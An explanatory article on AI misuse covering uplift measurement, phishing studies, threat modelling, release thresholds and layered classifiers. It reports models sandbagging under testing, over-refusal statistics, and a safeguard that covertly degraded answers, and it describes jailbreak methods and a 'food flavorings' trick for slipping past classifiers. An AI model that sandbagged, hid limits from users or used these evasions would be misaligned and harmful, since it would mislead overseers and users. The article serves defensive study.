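# Countering misuse of AI systems and restricting dangerous capabilities

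## What misuse is and the two ways to respond to it

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Known cases include fraud, blackmail, sexual images of people made without their consent, and attacks on computer networks. Developers and governments can respond in two broad ways. They can leave an ability available to everyone and try to stop its harmful uses, or they can restrict the ability itself, either by limiting who may use it or by building a model that lacks it. (A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot.) The choice is hard because most abilities that help criminals also help honest people, often including those whose job is to stop the criminals.

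### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetence. A doctor who harms a patient by trusting a chatbot's wrong dosage has not misused the chatbot in this sense, and a filter designed to detect criminals would not have prevented the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the term more broadly to include "nonmalicious misuse", such as students cheating on their homework.

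"Harmful" is the harder word to define. Anderljung and Hazell took their definition from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), who judged harm "from the victim's point of view" in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That works for fraud, where nobody disputes who the victim is, but less well for surveillance, because a government that scans faces in the street will call it policing even though the people it scans may consider it persecution. Brundage and colleagues themselves raise surveillance as a difficult case, since the same tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens.

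Anderljung and Hazell cite the Chinese government's use of such technology against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. They also describe the US government's October 2022 export controls on AI chips as a move against what it considers misuse. They admit that the concept is "undeniably contentious and political" and keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. That seems a sensible place to start, but whoever writes a developer's usage rules still has to decide the disputed cases.

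### Dual use and uplift

Someone who asks a chatbot to test an office network for weaknesses may be the technician who maintains the network and wants to fix them, or an intruder who wants to exploit them. Both need the same list of weaknesses, and they may well type the same words. Knowledge or an ability that serves both good and bad ends is called dual-use. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that attackers and defenders across computer security often rely on the same underlying knowledge. Brundage and colleagues went further and called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is".

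The facts that distinguish the technician from the intruder, such as an employment contract or who owns the network, lie outside the conversation. Anderljung and Hazell use nearly the same example, a question about the best ways to hack a network, and note that the maker of a language model often lacks the context to tell whether the request is legitimate. Asking the user doesn't help much, because an intruder can claim to be the technician.

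Even when the user is an intruder, the model may make little difference. Free scanning software and a search engine already turn up plenty of weaknesses. What matters is uplift: how much more harm a person can do with the AI system than with the other means they have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people do a task with the AI system and H is how well they do it with conventional tools alone. Say that volunteers with ordinary tools break into 2 of 20 practice networks, and similar volunteers who also have a model break into 6. Then U is 3. If the first group gets into none, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has turned people who posed no threat into people who do. The ratio does hide the starting point. Going from 1 success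 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 also gives a U of 3, and whether that matters depends on what one success can do, so the raw rates need to stand beside it. (In studies of ordinary work, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, "uplift" means any gain in performance from AI, with no suggestion of harm.)

A phisher sends a message that looks trustworthy to get the recipient to click a link, give up a password or move money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Their program searched the web for each person's email address, then had language models summarise the results in a short profile and write an email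 to fit it. Of the people who received generic phishing emails, 3.9% clicked, compared with 10.0% for the automatically personalised emails and 24.2% for emails personalised by humans.

The size of that uplift depends on the comparison. Per email, the automated phishing was about 2.6 times as effective as generic phishing, but only about 0.4 times as effective as phishing by a patient human who researches each victim. Each automated email cost about three cents, less than any human researcher would charge, so the attacker gains by sending more of them.

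Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reported a more alarming result from a smaller test. They divided 101 participants into four groups. In the group sent fully automated emails, 54% clicked, the same share as in the group sent emails by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. With only about 25 people per group, these figures are rough, and the larger study probably deserves more weight on the size of the effect. However, Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest tools and regard their result as a lower bound. Both teams counted clicks, and an attacker usually needs more than a click to steal money.

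### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell break misuse down into a sequence of steps called the Misuse Chain. An actor first acquires the capabilities needed, some from AI and some from elsewhere. The misuse then causes harm. Afterwards, other people respond by punishing the culprit, compensating the victim or changing the rules. Someone can intervene at each step.

Besides well-written text, a phisher needs a list of addresses, a domain to send from and usually a fake sign-in page. At the capability stage, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can log suspicious requests and investigate or limit accounts that keep producing text fit for spear phishing, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. This measure is weak on its own because a phishing email, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, is just an email. The malicious content is in the linked page or the attachment, which never passes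 through the model. Developers also can't log requests to models that people run on their own hardware, as Czybik and colleagues did with all of theirs.

The next measure is to intercept messages before they reach the victim. Email providers scan incoming messages and stop the suspicious ones. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that the company detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June. This filtering works without determining whether a machine wrote the message, and Anderljung and Hazell think that could make it the sturdier defence in the long run. Some messages will still get through. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the university test, advises organisations to assume that attackers will eventually take over some accounts, and to take steps in advance to contain the damage.

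The takedown of Tycoon2FA, a service that supplied phishing tools to other criminals, is an example of the response stage. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit moved against its infrastructure in March 2026. Phishing messages linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, and no single rival had replaced it at that scale. Some of the criminals may have changed channel, since Microsoft saw malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat program, rise to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level over the same period. Although the takedown responded to past fraud, it was also an intervention on capabilities, because it took a tool unrelated to any AI model away from future fraudsters.

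Measures late in the chain tend to be more precise because more facts are available by then. An email provider can check a message's sender and link, while an AI developer at the start has to guess whether the text will be misused. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, give the example of a ban on all text about violence, which would block some harmful content but also a novelist's work. They call the balance between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, offer a formula for it, and prefer later measures wherever those are enough. The case for acting early is much stronger for harms such as nerve agents, which have no late defense comparable to a spam filter against phishing.

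### Blocking, restricting access and leaving the capability out

A developer's options at the capability stage depend on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and people reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can check requests, keep records and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and run or alter them. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove protections. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

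Many of the checks on hosted models rely on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that developers train on examples to flag requests or answers in a forbidden category. Classifiers miss some forbidden content and also flag some harmless requests, which are called false positives.

Users who want forbidden help look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to provide it despite its safeguards. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes early jailbreaks, including switching to another language and presenting a dangerous question as part of a play script. A universal jailbreak works across most requests in a domain, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once.

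If the developer relies on blocking, the model keeps its skill at testing networks and everyone may use it, but safeguards are meant to block harmful requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes this approach for GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model. The company trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledges that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" can lead to a repair or a break-in, and that earlier restrictions got in the way of people acting in good faith.

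An access restriction depends on who the user is rather than what they request. In the same announcement, OpenAI launched a trusted access scheme, which gives verified users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Two months later the company added tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and users approved for the highest tier could get GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model with fewer limits on work such as finding vulnerabilities. The technician can apply for access, and so can the intruder, who would have to get past the checks.

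A capability restriction prevents the model from doing the task for anyone. One method is to remove the relevant material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL‑E 2. But a model that knew nothing about how intruders get into networks would be of little use to the technician testing one. Anderljung and Hazell call all three responses "capabilities interventions" because they all act at the start of the Misuse Chain, so their term covers a content filter as well as a cleaned-up dataset.

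The three overlap. Suppose a classifier blocks everything about breaking into networks because nobody can make it tell technicians from intruders. The model still has the skill, but ordinary users can't use it. If approved people are exempt, the block is effectively an access restriction. Something close to this already happens to penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and find the holes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that authorised testing can still run into refusals, and directs those testers to a more specialised model.

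Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places like email filters. A phishing email is an ordinary email, they say, so a model can only refuse to write phishing emails by refusing to write emails at all. Likewise, it could only be sure of never helping a bioterrorist by refusing all bioengineering requests. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

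The argument is convincing for phishing but goes too far as a general rule, because a developer may decide that refusing is worth the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for nude images, where the model can't determine whether the person consented and many developers refuse all such requests despite the loss. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more modestly that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, and that someone has to work out which.

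The three responses differ in what happens when they fail. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier, or a borrowed account that gets past an access check, gives the user the model's full ability. Neither works on a model that never learned the skill, although someone who holds the weights can try to teach it. Blocking makes it easier to fix restrictions that stop legitimate users, because a developer can loosen a classifier or exempt a hospital's security team fairly quickly but can't restore a missing ability as fast.

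### From early warnings to documented misuse

Most of these ideas are older than the systems they now apply to. In a 2018 report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, Brundage and colleagues forecast that AI would let attackers send spear phishing in bulk. They also asked whether developers could offer a capability through a central service without handing over the technology, and whether researchers could share risky results only with trusted organisations. OpenAI applied some of this caution in 2019 to GPT‑2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount how the company released the smallest of four versions in February and held back the largest for nine months because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.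 They found people discussing misuse on public forums but almost nobody doing it, and in the meantime students elsewhere had replicated the model. Solaiman (2023) recalls in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the staged release divided opinion. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, but the model's weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted model.

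In 2019, misuse of language models was mostly a worry about the future. By February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) could cite well-documented scams, fraud and blackmail in the *International AI Safety Report*, as well as real cyberattacks in which criminals and state-linked groups used AI. They found little systematic data on how common or severe the criminal uses are. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year on how they plan to manage such risks. Most of these measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Selective sharing with trusted organisations was an open research question in 2018, and security teams can now apply for it.

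## Anticipating misuse before a model is released

Someone has to think of a harmful use before a developer can block it or decide who should have the ability behind it. The usual tool is a threat model, a written account of who might misuse a system, for what purpose, by which steps, and where they would need its help. An experiment can check whether a fraudster who writes poor English gets more replies with the model than without it, whereas "criminals might use this for fraud" is too vague to test.

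### Writing a threat model

The analyst first sorts potential misusers by skill and resources, such as a teenager with a laptop, a trained chemist, a gang with money, and an intelligence service. The most worrying tend to be those who already have nearly everything they need to cause harm. An intelligence service may gain little from a model because it can hire most of the expertise the model offers, and a teenager without equipment or patience may be unable to use that expertise.

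For each actor, the analyst lists the harms they might want to cause, breaks the route to each harm into steps, and marks the steps where the actor would get stuck without help. Those steps usually matter most because help with them raises the plan's chance of success the most. If a plan has three independent steps, which an actor completes with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the whole plan succeeds about 4% of the time. Help that makes the first step certain raises this to 4.5%, while help that raises the third step's probability to 0.5 raises it to about 40%. Crimes that make money through volume are an exception, because a model that only saves time on an easy step lets the criminal repeat the whole plan thousands of times.

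The developer decides in advance which result would trigger safeguards, and testers then find out whether the model supplies the missing help. They repeat the exercise for each new model and whenever an investigator discovers a misuse that was not on the list. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology gives similar guidance in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which it issued in draft in 2024 and 2025. It advises developers to profile likely threats and to estimate a planned model's dangerous capabilities before they build it.

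The following example of a threat model concerns a lone fraudster who wants to steal money through phishing and has ordinary computer skills, a few hundred dollars and a poor command of the victims' language.

| Step | Is the fraudster stuck without a model? | What testers check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | No, but the research is slow | How many profiles of strangers the model can compile in an hour | Leave web research open; flag accounts that profile strangers in bulk |
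| Write the message | Partly, because clumsy writing puts people off | Whether more people click on the model's emails than on generic ones in a training exercise | Refuse requests that state the fraud openly; leave ordinary email writing open |
| Make a fake sign-in page | Partly, because other criminals sell ready-made ones | Whether the model will imitate a real bank's page | Block; exempt verified security trainers |
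| Deliver the message | Often, because email filters stop much of it | Whether the model's help gets more messages through | Add no safeguard unless the rate rises; share the results with email providers |
| Answer victims who reply | Yes, beyond a few conversations at once | How many simulated victims one user can keep talking | Limit volume; investigate accounts that ask many strangers for money |
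| Collect the money | Yes, because banks freeze suspicious accounts | Whether the model offers more than public advice | Refuse help with laundering; rely on banks for the rest |

Only the fake page gets a firm block, because few honest people need a copy of a bank's sign-in page and those who do can usually prove it. The uplift is best documented for the phishing email, in the university test by Czybik and colleagues, but the safeguard for such emails is weak because they look so much like ordinary correspondence.

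The decisions on delivery and payment assume a model that only writes. Developers and users can add agentic scaffolding, software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on the results. The model might then do some of the delivery and payment work itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, warns that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model and can enable help that the bare model would withhold. Testers therefore need to try the model with the tools its users will have.

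### Testing whether the model helps

Automated tests provide the evidence that is easiest to gather. A program gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results, so a developer can test every version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats these scores as proxies. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high one doesn't prove that the model has it. The framework also treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

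Experts such as virologists and penetration testers can try to get dangerous help out of the model and judge whether its answers would work, which turns up problems that written test questions miss. But their success doesn't show that a novice would succeed, because novices often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Probing also usually lacks a comparison group. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in November 2026 that four chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. That is alarming, but it doesn't by itself show how much worse the plans would have been if the investigators had used a search engine instead.

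Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who have only conventional tools, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Scores from experts working without models were available for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could give.

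*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study with different results. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not the models. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

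Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The uplift ratio U is therefore about 0.8, and the difference is well within chance. The group with models looked better on partial progress. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages at a higher rate than the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

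This trial is the largest of its kind yet published, but it was too small to rule out that the models helped novices. Only nine people finished. By the standard formula, a trial with a starting rate of 6.6% needs at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate, and this one had fewer than 80. It does show that a model can score high on biology questions while novices using it have little success in the lab.

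The choice of participants matters too. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons concerns "novices" with a basic technical background, while Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience affected how much participants benefited, but they could check this only on the cell-growing task.

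No trial can ethically recruit people who intend to kill, or have participants acquire and release a real pathogen. A student working for eight weeks is also a poor proxy for an attacker who has a year and a motive to kill. Developers had moved on to newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

Trials of earlier models mostly found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one from 2024 with 15 teams and another with 30 experts, neither of which found significant uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It also lists a later trial that found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Better models may explain the increase, but differences between the tasks may also explain some of it, since most public trials have tested planning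 and looking things up rather than laboratory work.

### Where developers set the threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The last is mostly a concern about losing control of AI rather than about misuse.

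| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or with suitable equipment completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
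| What OpenAI must do | Put safeguards in place before release | Put safeguards in place during development, and halt further development until it has specified adequate ones |

The fixed date in the biological threshold is sensible because, if developers compared each model with whatever was available that month, they could all point to a rival that already gave the same help. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. They found that several measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

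OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, it must be measurable, the harm in the threat model must be severe, people must have been unable to achieve the same outcome with older tools, and the damage must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. People could already phish with older tools, which is enough to rule phishing out, so the fraudster in the table would never trigger a High threshold, however good the emails. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards for harms of that size.

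OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold for harm than the older document. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of severe harm as the older document defines it. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ. Even so, the top two of the new framework's three tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the older document's High and Critical levels almost word for word.

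Both documents give numbers for the harm but not for how much assistance counts as "meaningful". It is unclear from the wording whether the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory trial qualifies, so OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic judgment from all the evidence. Other companies are no more exact. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores are based on what companies have written down. Their practice may be better, but outsiders can hold them only to what is written.

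### Working backwards from an attack

Threat modelling starts with a person and works forward to the harm they could cause. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and co-authors applied this method to terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. The paper examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments at each stage of a model's life could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

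Casper explained the reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The paper defines a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Casper said two things are predictable about a very large event of this kind. The likely routes to mass harm are biological, chemical and cyber, which developers and government institutes already test for. The attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight frontier model.

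The prediction about the model is the more useful of the two. A developer that studies only its own product may conclude that its safeguards are good enough, but a terrorist can choose the least protected model capable of the job. The prediction about the routes is harder to test because the paper covers only cyber, biological and chemical attacks. A bombing planned with a chatbot would fall outside it. Casper's stated aims were to help prevent the first attack and, if one happens, to have a better-informed discussion ready so that a second doesn't follow.

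### What the lists miss

Some misuse doesn't resemble anything on a list of known risks. Juelich, a co-author of the pre-mortem, also interviewed former members of Boko Haram and a rival jihadist group in Nigeria. In *the handler was the app*, dexteringram retells one case from that study, in which a commander asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across the trenches around army bases. The fighters practised the jump and then took a base. A filter for weapons questions would probably not have flagged a question about motorcycles. Neither OpenAI framework lists attacks with conventional weapons as a category. In September a contributor to Breaking Defense (2026) warned developers not to underestimate how much people who plan bombings and shootings can benefit from easier access to public information.

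Developers could look for such uses by asking testers to find any serious harm they can, instead of working through set categories. Few developers commit to doing this. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the 12 companies scores near zero for their processes for identifying unknown risks.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Failing a test is evidence that a model is safe, but a score near the top removes that evidence without proving that the model is dangerous. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, and several companies did the same for biological weapons in 2025. They may have acted early, judging by that summer's laboratory trial, but the trial could not rule out an uplift of two and a half times, and safeguards can be loosened later while an attack is irreversible.

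A low score may also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model performs differently under test than in real conditions. Its response is to either find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

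In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Adding each discovered misuse to the threat model is necessary, but a threat model updated only this way always lags behind attackers. The paper proposes that analysts systematically generate catastrophic scenarios, refine them, and combine them with quantitative estimates.

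The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough, because insurers can price a truck bomb using building costs and the damage from earlier bombs, but have no such record for most AI scenarios. Even a rough price would give developers a reason to test for a scenario that has not happened yet, and would let others challenge the assumptions behind the price.

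## Blocking harmful requests in a model that people are using

Once a developer has a threat model, it knows which kinds of help it wants to withhold. It then has to decide which requests to block while many people are using the model at once, usually within seconds and without knowing who is asking. No single check is good enough, so developers combine several. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes these as complementary layers of protection.

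### The layers a request passes through

If a user asks a hosted model to copy a bank's sign-in page, as the fraudster in the earlier threat model would, the model itself may refuse. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests it should refuse and rewards the responses that human raters prefer. Some developers replace many of the raters with another AI system that applies written principles.

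This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its abilities in place, so a jailbreak can still bring them out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, someone who can retrain the model may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo this training. If developers respond by making the model refuse more often, it may also refuse ordinary medical questions, a problem known as over-refusal.

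Classifiers add a check that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. An input classifier examines the request, and an output classifier examines the answer. The output check matters most when a request that looks harmless gets an answer that looks harmful. The quickest way to make a classifier is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text is harmful, but running one on every exchange is slow and expensive. A model trained specifically for the task takes longer to develop but costs less to run.

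The developer can also monitor the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple formula, trained on examples, that detects patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany harmful content. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

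When one of these checks flags an exchange, the system can refuse, give a safer answer, such as general advice on how banks protect their sign-in pages, or fall back, which means handing the request to a less capable model. In more serious cases, the developer can end the session, send the exchange to a human reviewer, suspend the account or contact the police. Reviewers are better at ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. Developers can also look for patterns across an account's history, since a person can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent.

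### Building a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of how to build such a classifier. The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the example constitution blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed categories are essential because they limit what the classifier blocks.

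A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and add a pool of harmless requests collected from contractors. They then train an existing language model on the labelled examples.

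The output classifier has the harder job because users watch an answer appear a few words at a time. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

The developer has to choose the score at which the classifier blocks an answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. One approach is to decide what share of ordinary traffic to block and set the threshold to match. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for most of its comparisons so that each classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a research collection of chatbot logs. The developer then measures how many attacks get through and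 how many harmless requests are blocked, revises the rules used to train the classifier, and trains it again. A chemist can help revise the rules without knowing how to program, by reading them and pointing out errors.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarises how the classifiers built by Sharma and colleagues cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in a test set from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals on the company's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype had refused far more requests because the researchers had prioritised resistance to attack.

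### Reducing the cost

When separate classifiers checked requests and answers, an attacker could evade them by telling the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier would then see only an answer about food flavorings. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the checks used 50% more compute because a larger model had to examine every answer.

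To save compute, a small classifier checked all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the large classifier. The small classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggered a second check, which the user never noticed.

In the final version a linear probe does the initial screening. It computes

p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

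The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange with an innocent opening would train the probe to flag innocent openings. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens and weighted each position's training error in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Positions with low scores then have little effect on training, while high scores in harmless exchanges have a large one. The averaging also prevents one odd word from stopping an answer.

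The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined their scores to make the final decision. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they did better together than either did alone. The table compares the four systems.

| System | Computing cost of the checks, relative to separate classifiers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
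| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model, and describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it. Its main advantages are that it uses little compute and has a better record against attackers, which was measured in a different kind of test. The 0.05% comes from a month of trial use alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts every flagged query, including any that were harmful.

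### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people if malicious ones are rare. Take an invented case in which 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of those and fires on 1% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f),

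where b is the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

Catching all 100 malicious sessions would hardly change the result, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. Lowering the false-positive rate f to 0.05% cuts the false alarms to about 500 and makes about 16% of flags correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions. These figures depend on b, the share of sessions that are malicious, which nobody knows well. If malicious sessions are ten times rarer than assumed here, the 16% falls to about 2%.

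The developer should decide how to respond to flags based on the share that are correct. If each flag takes five minutes to review, a million sessions require about 840 hours of review with the 1% classifier and about 50 with the 0.05% classifier. Suspending an account over a single flag would be unfair with either classifier. Falling back to another model is easier to justify, because a harmless user who is flagged still gets an answer.

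Rates per query are also easy to confuse with rates per session. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is per query. If a harmless session contained 50 queries and each had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 2.5% of harmless sessions would include at least one flag. Real flags cluster around certain subjects rather than occurring independently, so most users rarely trigger one, while a biologist may trigger them all day.

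Low precision is also a reason to tell users when a safeguard has acted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard degraded answers for work on building frontier language models without telling users, as Silicon Canals reported. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, to describe a visible fallback instead.

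The Frontier Model Forum lists a similar tactic, called tar pitting, among experimental safeguards against biological weapons. An attacker who doesn't know about the block can't easily search for wording that avoids it. But if most flags are wrong, most of the people who get deliberately bad answers are honest, and they have no reason to look for better ones. Anthropic now makes probing its safeguards more expensive by charging users, including honest ones, for biology requests blocked before any answer appears. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

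### Fable 5 and biology

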